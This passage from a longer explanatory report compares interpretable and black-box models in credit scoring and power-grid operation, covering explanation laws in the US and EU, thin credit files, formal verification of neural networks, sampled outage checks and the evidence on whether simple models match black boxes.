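| Length of history | 200 | 215 | 205 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 560 | 670 | 603 | 110 | 43 |

Missed payments are the main reason in the first comparison and card balances in the second. Both answers are accurate, and the model is as simple as credit models get. Neither answer guarantees that she would be approved if she improved on that factor. If she reduced her card balances to match the applicants just above the cut-off, she would score 588 and the lender would refuse her again.

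A neural network or a set of boosted trees has no separate points for each input, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The lender can still explain a refusal with SHAP, which needs a comparison group, or with a counterfactual, which needs a way to weigh changes in different inputs against each other.

A complex model also has far more inputs than a letter can list, so the lender has to group them. Suppose ten inputs that describe card balances each lower the applicant's score by 4 points, and one that describes missed payments lowers it by 25. Missed payments rank first if the lender compares the inputs individually, but card balances rank first, with a total of 40 points, if it adds related inputs together.

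Explanation tools can still work reasonably well on lending models. Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, to test several of them. Blattner told Gilson (2022), in *Trust but Verify*, that they were "cautiously optimistic" because the right tool worked well on a complex model. She warned lenders against picking one off the shelf and hoping it works. The more complex models predicted default more accurately and, to the researchers' surprise, were more equal across demographic groups.

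These results suggest that having to give reasons doesn't rule out complex models, although Blattner said US lenders were avoiding them for fear of breaking fair-lending rules.

### Applicants with thin files

Some people's credit files contain too little information for any model to judge them well. Blattner and Nelson studied this using TransUnion's credit records for 50 million Americans. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted which mortgage applicants would default.

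Lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. The score's AUROC was 7% lower for applicants from racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. (The researchers had to estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, and income from other records.)

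Thin files, which have few accounts or a short history, were part of the reason. The AUROC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

An unreliable score can hurt a good applicant even if it isn't biased against her. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the lender gives less weight to a noisy score and more to the average applicant. With a single score, the lender's estimate is

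estimate = (h × score + h₀ × average) / (h + h₀)

where h measures how precise the score is and h₀ how closely applicants cluster around the average. Suppose applicants average 580, the lender wants an estimate of at least 600, and two people both score 640. If h equals h₀ for the first, whose file is thick, the lender's estimate for her is 610. If h is only a third of h₀ for the second, whose file is thin, the estimate is 595, and the lender refuses him. (If the average were above the cut-off, noise would instead help weak applicants get loans.)

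A better model would do little to narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using a logistic regression with 35 inputs and two kinds of tree-based model with 219. The gap was similar for the simple and complex models. Training a separate model for each group didn't meaningfully narrow it, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in training. Blattner and Nelson didn't test a neural network, but these results give little reason to expect that one would close the gap.

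Differences in the files mattered much more. The researchers sorted applicants into nine groups by past defaults, the thickness of the file and whether it included a mortgage. The mix of files accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap (for minority applicants, 0.025 of a 0.054 gap in AUROC). This is a rough calculation, and opening more accounts wouldn't necessarily make a person as predictable as someone who already has them.

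Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often leave out, didn't narrow the gap. One possible explanation is that repayment is harder to predict for people with less stable incomes, whatever the lender knows about them.

Blattner and Nelson simulated a market in which credit scores were equally precise for every group, and the gaps in mortgage approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people it already made economic sense to approve. A refusal can also keep an applicant's credit file thin, because someone who can't borrow can't build a record of repaying.

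### Notices to applicants in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require creditors to give specific reasons when they refuse credit or take other "adverse action", such as cutting a credit limit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who turns a person down because of a consumer report to notify that person, and this applies to landlords and employers as well as lenders.

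The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed black-box models in two circulars. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify any. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons on the government's sample forms. Ticking a box was enough only if the reason was specific and was a principal reason for the refusal, so a lender couldn't just choose the closest match.

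Two lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the bureau's second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty instead of resolving it.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. He added that the bureau was cutting back enforcement, that guidance was generally not binding, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

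Lenders still have to give specific reasons, even when they use complex models, because the withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B. But applicants can no longer rely on the bureau's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, and the bureau has said it won't prioritise action against lenders who depart from the withdrawn guidance. State authorities and other federal regulators can still act.

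### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors also check how banks manage their models, but this protects the bank more than the applicant. On April 17, 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the guidance that had applied since 2011. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models. A bank loses little by refusing one good borrower, so it can manage this risk well and still give applicants poor reasons.

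The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk but doesn't prohibit black-box models. Reviewers would ideally assess the theory behind a model. Where that isn't practical, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. It also advises banks to compare predictions with actual outcomes and to keep monitoring a model once it's in use. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, so the bank should still test them, even though it may not receive the code or data.

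The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The change also rescinded 1997 guidance on how to examine credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

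The guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but not generative AI, such as language models, or AI agents that act on their own. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers credit decisions among other uses and suggests judging a system by the possible consequences of failure, not by its technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

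The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

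Some banks are trying to study the internal workings of language models. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two Barclays researchers about using this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, to monitor AI systems. Such monitoring might warn a bank that a model is behaving unusually, but it wouldn't by itself give an applicant a reason for being refused.

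### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that it does if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The court rejected the argument that credit bureaus only calculate scores and that lenders make the decisions.

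In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but refused to say more because the rest was a trade secret. The information it had given her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the operator's refusal hard to understand.

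An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of other scores from the surrounding year, so she could check the explanation. These requirements suggest that the model was a table of points rather than a neural network, in which case the obstacle to explaining her score was secrecy rather than complexity.

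The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A company also can't use a model's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough.

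The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about how credit models generally work wouldn't be enough. If the weighting that Dun & Bradstreet described to CK didn't match the real assessment, the company had to explain the difference. If it believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much CK could see. Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied her access to trade secrets.

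Since November 20, 2026, the EU's new consumer credit directive has given borrowers further rights. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes Article 18(8), which applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. An applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, these rights still apply if a loan officer made the final decision.

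Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, except those that detect fraud.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies to lenders. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists credit assessment among the uses for which the postponed rules will apply from December 2, 2027. But the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

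Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 apply. Whether Article 86 applies yet may make little difference to most borrowers, because it covers only cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

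### Legal explanations that don't help

Several researchers argued in 2026 that a lender can satisfy these laws without helping the applicant. SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails. SmarterArticles also reports that the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues support part of this criticism by showing that a counterfactual can be perfectly accurate and still not reveal whether the refusal was a mistake.

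The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly if they don't know the reasons. On this view, an explanation only has to give the applicant enough information to begin a challenge, even if it doesn't prove that the lender was wrong.

CK's case supports both sides. She demanded an explanation and found that what the company had told her didn't fit the decision, which she probably wouldn't have discovered otherwise. But an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling more than five years later. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a contract worth €10 a month.

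How much an explanation helps also depends on why the lender refused. If the woman who scored 560 learns that her card balances counted against her, she can check them. She may find that her file includes a debt she has already repaid, and correcting it might get her the loan. An applicant with a thin file may learn only that his credit history is short, which is true and leaves him nothing to correct. The right to a human review could be more useful to him, because he could show the lender evidence missing from the file, such as years of rent paid on time.

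## What would make a neural network safe to use on a power grid?

A grid operator needs a model's reasons less than a refused loan applicant does, because the operator can check the model's answer. The grid's layout, the demand and the generator settings determine how much power flows through each line, so a conventional program with this information can calculate whether a neural network's proposed settings would overload anything. The hard parts are finding time to check every proposal and knowing the true state of the grid.

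### What a grid operator has to do

A grid operator has to match supply to demand from second to second. If generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and automatic equipment may cut off blocks of customers to prevent a collapse. The operator also has to keep voltages within limits and prevent any line from carrying so much power that it overheats, because a hot line stretches and may sag into a tree.

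The grid must also keep working after the loss of any one component, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), bring 240 MW to a city. Each carries 80 MW. But if one fails, its power immediately shifts to the other two, which then carry 120 MW each and may fail as well. The operator has to act before a failure, for example by running a power station in the city so that the lines bring in only 200 MW, which two lines can carry.

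### Where operators use neural networks

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the tools of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages 90% of the state's electricity demand. Two of them forecast battery charge and the power use of large flexible customers. Most of the models in these tools are not neural networks, but a neural network provides extra forecasts for some extreme weather, which has fewer past cases to learn from.

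Forecasting models are vulnerable to distribution shift. When Covid-19 lockdowns closed offices, shops and factories in spring 2020, models trained on normal weekdays tended to overestimate demand. But grid operators see actual demand within minutes and keep spare generation ready for forecast errors, while a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

Operators have been slower to let models choose grid settings. ERCOT says the program it uses to find the cheapest safe settings is slow enough to limit its real-time studies, but it lists machine learning only as a possible way to speed the program up. ERCOT blames slow adoption partly on the difficulty of explaining models' outputs, and describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

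Other operators were also cautious. PJM (2024), which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wrote after its own trials that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators, reported that researchers were still scoping automated decision support.

### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada*, 2003). The blackout shows what can happen when operators have the wrong information, although none of the systems that failed was a neural network.

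The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability in the region where the blackout began. It used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to calculate voltages and flows. Another program then simulated outages to check the N-1 rule. At about 12:15, the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because it was treating a disconnected line as working. An analyst corrected the line's status but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

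Someone noticed the problem at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because it had the wrong status for a second line. That line had touched a tree and shut down at 14:02, and an operator mistakenly told the engineer that it was still working. The shutdown mattered only because of its effect on the estimator, since it didn't significantly change power flows in northern Ohio, where the trouble started. Both programs were fully back in service only at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

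Meanwhile, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio, froze shortly after 14:14, and the control room didn't know. The company's computer staff restarted a server at 15:08 but didn't confirm with the operators that the alarms were working. Starting at 15:05, three of the company's main lines shut down after touching overgrown trees. Neighbouring companies phoned with warnings, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted them because their own outdated information looked normal. By 15:46, the only step that might have prevented the wider blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that.

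In Endsley's terms, FirstEnergy's operators lost perception and MISO lost foresight. MISO's estimator at least failed visibly, because the measurements didn't match its model of the grid. An ordinary neural network given the same wrong line status would have produced an answer as usual.

### A network that imitates optimal power flow

An optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate this calculation on four test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

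The inputs are the active and reactive power that customers need at each bus. Active power does useful work, while reactive power sustains the magnetic fields in equipment such as motors. The researchers tried two designs:

- **The power network** outputs the power and voltage setting of each generator. A conventional program then calculates the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. This was 40 to 140 times faster than the full optimisation.
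- **The voltage network** outputs the voltage at every bus, and simple arithmetic gives the currents, line flows and generation. This was about 6,800 to 60,000 times faster.

Each network learned from 40,000 solved cases in which every load was between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. On 5,000 new cases, the networks scored at least 95.8% for how close their costs came to the optimum, and on average they broke the grid's limits only slightly.

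The average overload can be small even when one case is dangerous. If one case in 5,000 overloads a line by 500 MW, it adds only 0.1 MW to the average. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total. On the largest grid, the total demand implied by the voltage network's output was wrong by only 0.8%, but the error at individual loads averaged 10.5%.

A network could break no limits in 5,000 random cases and still have a true violation rate as high as 0.06%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a network that chose new settings every five minutes would break a limit about 63 times a year. Testing every combination of load levels is impossible, because even the smallest grid has 42 loads, and trying only the highest and lowest active power at each would take 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, runs.

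### Proving a limit for every input in a range

Formal verification can cover all of those combinations without running them. In this invented example, a network predicts a line's load, as a percentage of its limit, from a city's demand d, which ranges from 60 to 100 MW.

- A = max(0, d − 80)
- B = max(0, d − 40)
- loading = 45 + B − A

The simplest approach is to find the range of each neuron separately. A is between 0 and 20, and B is between 20 and 60, so the loading can't exceed 45 + 60 − 0 = 105%. This bound is correct but too high to show that the line is safe. It combines B's highest value, which occurs when demand is 100 MW, with A's lowest value, which occurs only when demand is 80 MW or less.

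CROWN, the method that Giraud and colleagues used, gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It finds straight lines that lie above and below each neuron's output. Here B is always equal to d − 40, and A is never less than d − 80, so

loading ≤ 45 + (d − 40) − (d − 80) = 85

This proves that the power line stays within its limit at every demand from 60 to 100 MW. In a network with more layers, the software carries the bounds from one layer to the next. It also searches for the bounding lines that give the tightest result, since the equally valid bound A ≥ 0 would have given 105% again. If the result is still too loose, the software can split the demand range at the point where a neuron switches on, here 80 MW, and bound each part separately.

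The researchers also used a fast version of this method during training, adding the bounds on the worst violations to the loss so that training reduced them along with the ordinary errors. They then used the slower, more precise version to certify an upper bound on how far each limit could be exceeded.

The table shows the largest voltage violations for the voltage network, as a fraction of normal voltage.

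| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: certified ceiling | Worst-case training: worst in 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the largest grid, the network with ordinary training did better in tests, but its certified ceiling on violations was 53 times normal voltage, compared with 0.35 times for the other network. The true worst case could be anywhere between the worst test result and the ceiling, so a violation as large as the ceiling may not be possible. The network with the lower ceiling may therefore be safer, easier to analyse, or both.

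These ceilings are still too high for real use. If the lower limit is 94% of normal voltage, a violation of 0.35 would put the voltage at 59% of normal. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may need to fall further. They ruled out overloaded lines completely only on the 57-bus grid. Some generator settings could also exceed their limits, but an operator can cap those, unlike a line flow or a voltage elsewhere on the grid.

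The certified voltages can also differ from the real ones. The certificate covers the voltages the network predicts, but if these imply the wrong demand at some buses, the real grid will settle at different voltages. Worst-case training made this mismatch worse on the largest grid, where the average error at individual loads rose from 10.5% to 15.1%. The power network avoids the mismatch by using a conventional program for the rest of the grid. But the researchers couldn't carry the bounds through that program, so they could certify only the generators' own settings.

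### What a certificate covers

Getting these bounds did not require working out what any neuron represents, so a network's behaviour can have proven limits even if the network remains a black box. This approach works on a grid because engineers can write down which outputs are safe. A lender could use similar methods to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, but it could not prove that a particular refusal was correct, because no equation determines who will repay.

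A certificate applies only to the range of inputs it was calculated for. If a heatwave pushed one load to 105% of its nominal value, the networks tested by Giraud and colleagues would have no guarantee. An operator can easily check whether measured loads are in range, but would find it much harder to confirm the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on.

The certificate also assumes a fixed grid layout. These networks have no input for which lines are working, so if a line failed and demand stayed the same, they would output the same settings. But the equations that convert voltages into line flows would have changed, so the certificate would no longer apply. It also doesn't show that the grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires a separate check of each possible outage.

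### Checking a random sample of outages

Simulating every outage in full after every proposed change can take too long, so operators often use a quick linear approximation to estimate how the flows would shift, and skip the outages that look safe. Manoharan (2026) tested this approach in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. On a stressed test grid with 1,354 buses, 33.5% of the outages that the approximation marked as safe would have overloaded a line, and a 10% safety margin didn't help.

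Manoharan proposes using the approximation only to decide which outages to check first:

1. Give every possible outage a danger score using the approximation.
2. Choose a random sample of outages, ignoring the scores, and simulate each one in full.
3. Start with the outages that have the lowest scores. If the sampled ones among them show that few would cause an overload, widen the group to include higher scores and test again. Stop when the evidence is no longer strong enough.
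4. Skip the unsampled outages in the last group that passed, and simulate all the others in full.

The size of the sample depends on how much risk the operator will accept. Let α be the largest acceptable share of dangerous outages in the skipped group, and δ the acceptable chance of being wrong. If none of the n sampled outages in the group causes an overload, the sample is large enough when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

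With α = 15% and δ = 10%, n must be at least 15. If more than 15% of the group were dangerous, there would be less than a 9% chance that 15 random outages would all turn out safe. For α = 5%, the operator needs 45. (The version that Manoharan tested also chooses among eight sample sizes, which raises the first figure from 15 to 27.)

The guarantee holds no matter how the controller chose its settings, so the controller can be a black box. It also holds if the approximation is poor, because the sample comes from the outages the operator is deciding about now, not from past data. A poor approximation only means the operator has to simulate more outages.

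| Test grid | Outages to consider | Outages that would overload a line | Outages simulated in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 71% |
| 300 buses | about 268 | 4% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | about 1,749 | 34% | 47% |

(These results are for α = 15%. One table in the paper gives 23% for the last figure, but the paper's other results fit 47%.)

On all three grids, no more than 1.2% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload. In another test on the 300-bus grid, Manoharan replaced the usual way of setting generators with a controller that minimised cost and ignored the N-1 rule. The share of dangerous outages rose from 30% to 61%. With a threshold based on the old settings, 16.6% of the skipped outages were dangerous, which was too many. With the random sample, the figure was 4.3%, but the operator had to simulate 84% of the outages in full.

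The guarantee is much weaker than the N-1 rule, which doesn't allow any dangerous outages. With α = 5%, 200 outages that the method treats as safe to skip could include ten that would overload a line. With α = 1%, the operator would have to simulate every outage on the two smaller grids and 76% of them on the largest. The method also counts a slight overload the same as one that could black out a region, so Manoharan suggests always simulating the most serious outages.

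With a 10% chance of being wrong, the guarantee would also allow about 29 failures a day if the operator ran the check every five minutes. The method did far better in simulations. Across almost 396,000 checks, the share of skipped outages that were dangerous practically never exceeded 15%.

The guarantee covers overloaded lines but not voltages, which were a serious weakness around Cleveland and Akron in 2003. Manoharan also didn't test it with a trained neural network as the controller. On a small grid, the time saved may not be worth the extra risk. Simulating every outage on the 300-bus grid took about three seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the new method, so an operator with three seconds to spare should check them all.

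### When the measurements are wrong

Both the certificates and the random sample rely on accurate data about the grid. If the operator's data showed a disconnected line as working, as MISO's did in 2003, every simulated outage would start from the wrong layout. All the sampled outages could then appear safe even if some were dangerous.

A false measurement can also fall within the certified range. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, the pens on some control-room charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. If a neural network had received such frozen demand readings, its certificate would have covered its settings for the old demand, not the actual demand.

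ERCOT reports that wrong input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. It is developing a tool that uses statistical tests and machine learning to find such problems faster.

An operator can catch some false readings by comparing readings with one another, because the power flowing into a bus must equal the power flowing out. The operator can also check when each reading last changed, and install a separate alarm that sounds if the main alarm system stops, which FirstEnergy didn't have. An interpretable model would need the same safeguards, because it would also calculate its settings from any false readings.

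## Should an interpretable model replace the black box, or is thorough testing enough?

A grid operator can use a neural network without understanding it because a conventional program can check its settings. Doctors, judges and lenders mostly have no such program. They can choose a model simple enough to follow or rely on a black box that has done well in tests. Rudin argues for the simple model. The philosopher Alex John London defended the tested black box in 2019, arguing that medicine already accepts treatments nobody fully understands once trials show that they work. The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm argued the same year that black boxes are justified when they give the best results, when they inspire new inquiry, or when their wrong answers do little harm.

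### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin writes that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features (tables with columns such as age or blood pressure). At least for such data, Rudin rejects as a myth the common assumption that a black box must be more accurate than a simple model.

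The best-known example is this list, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

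share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning. Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. She also cites more direct evidence for her claim, from studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

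Her work on New York City's electrical grid shows how a readable model can improve accuracy. The team predicted failures from messy records, including free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found were simple ones with carefully built inputs.

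A team could also use an interpretable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the cleaned data. The New York study is therefore a good argument for building an interpretable model, but a weaker one for using it to make the final decisions.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the competition's data, and one built by her team won a prize. She blames the popularity of black boxes partly on money, because a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. The seller of a faulty score also doesn't bear the consequences, such as a prison sentence for the person scored.

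### How additive models work

The prize-winning credit model was an additive model, like the explainable boosting machine. Additive models are the main rival to black boxes on tables of data. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, give the general form:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Each g is the curve for one input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To fit a curve, the software typically adds together simple shapes,

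g(x) = c₁b₁(x) + c₂b₂(x) + …

and chooses the multipliers c to match past cases, with a penalty for wiggly curves to limit overfitting. A doctor can then look at the curve for age, for example, and see at what age the risk starts to rise and by how much.

This simplicity means that the effect of one input can't depend on another, so separate curves for pulse and temperature can't reproduce the invented network any more than logistic regression can. The usual solution is to add a heatmap for the pair, g₁₂(x₁, x₂), as explainable boosting machines do for a few pairs of inputs. The model still can't represent effects that depend on three or more inputs at once unless an analyst builds a suitable input by hand.

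A model can have this form and still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heatmaps in leading additive models are so irregular that nobody can meaningfully check them against what experts know. He restricts each heatmap to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Having many heatmaps can also make a model hard to read. A model with 66 inputs, as many as version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, has 2,145 possible pairs.

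### The Rashomon set

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept, the set is

{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

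If a hospital tests two models on 500 patients and one gets 400 right while the other gets 405, the difference is too small to show which is better. Both therefore belong in the set of models that perform about equally well. This set is likely to be large when data are limited or the outcome depends partly on chance. Rudin argues that a large and varied set probably includes a simple model, although finding it may take a lot of computing.

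This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The set also depends on the best model available. Rudin measures it against boosted trees. A simple model that was close enough to the best in 2019 could drop out of the set when someone invents a more accurate method.

A large Rashomon set also makes individual decisions less certain. Suppose equally accurate models give different results for a loan applicant. A lender that uses a readable one can truthfully explain why it refused her, but it would have approved her if it had used another model from the set. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such conflicting results as grounds for challenging the decision, and those grounds apply to both readable models and black boxes.

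### Is the accuracy gap still small?

Older comparisons mostly support Rudin. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers, published up to November 2024, that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though this advantage shrank over time. But the datasets were typically small, with a median of 1,400 cases and seven inputs, and only 25 came from health and biomedical research. Of the networks whose depth was reported, 70% had only one hidden layer.

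Since then, a new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, has taken the lead. It is a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given past cases with their outcomes and a new case, it predicts the new outcome without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that compares such models with older methods on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so a method rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it about 91% of the time. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one of the competing models, gives the standings for October 2026. The table shows the highest-rated version of each method.

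| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, the foundation model should beat the additive model on about 98% of datasets, but the size of its advantage is more modest. A gap of 20.6% means the best method's error is about a fifth lower than the additive model's. For a yes/no question, where the error is one minus the AUROC, this is roughly the difference between AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.921. Some of the best method's lead will also be due to luck, because it is the best of 99 entries on each dataset.

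The additive model performs much closer to boosted trees, one of the black boxes Rudin compared against in 2019. Her claim has held up fairly well for the methods of that time, but newer networks outperform the additive model.

Other studies suggest that this gap varies from one field to another:

- **Credit:** in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUROC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets of loan defaults. The result would be more relevant to Rudin's claim if the comparison had been with an additive model.
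- **Intensive care:** in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759 on two large collections of intensive care records, while boosted trees scored 0.819 and 0.792. It did slightly better than the trees on small diabetes and heart disease datasets.
- **Calibration:** *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested whether such models give accurate probabilities, using simulated patients whose true risk the researchers knew. Its conclusion is in its title. It also cites a systematic review in which earlier machine learning methods predicted clinical outcomes no better than logistic regression.

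Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes high-stakes decisions difficult. TabArena excludes data with distribution shift and splits each dataset at random, so relying on a shortcut doesn't lower a model's score. Every method also gets the same fixed data, but in discussing New York, Rudin argued that analysts improve the data after reading the model. Testing her claim would require giving teams of analysts the same raw records and giving only some of the teams readable models.

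Developers who want an interpretable model have to try several kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, such as prices, but no method was reliably best at predicting categories, such as whether a borrower will default.

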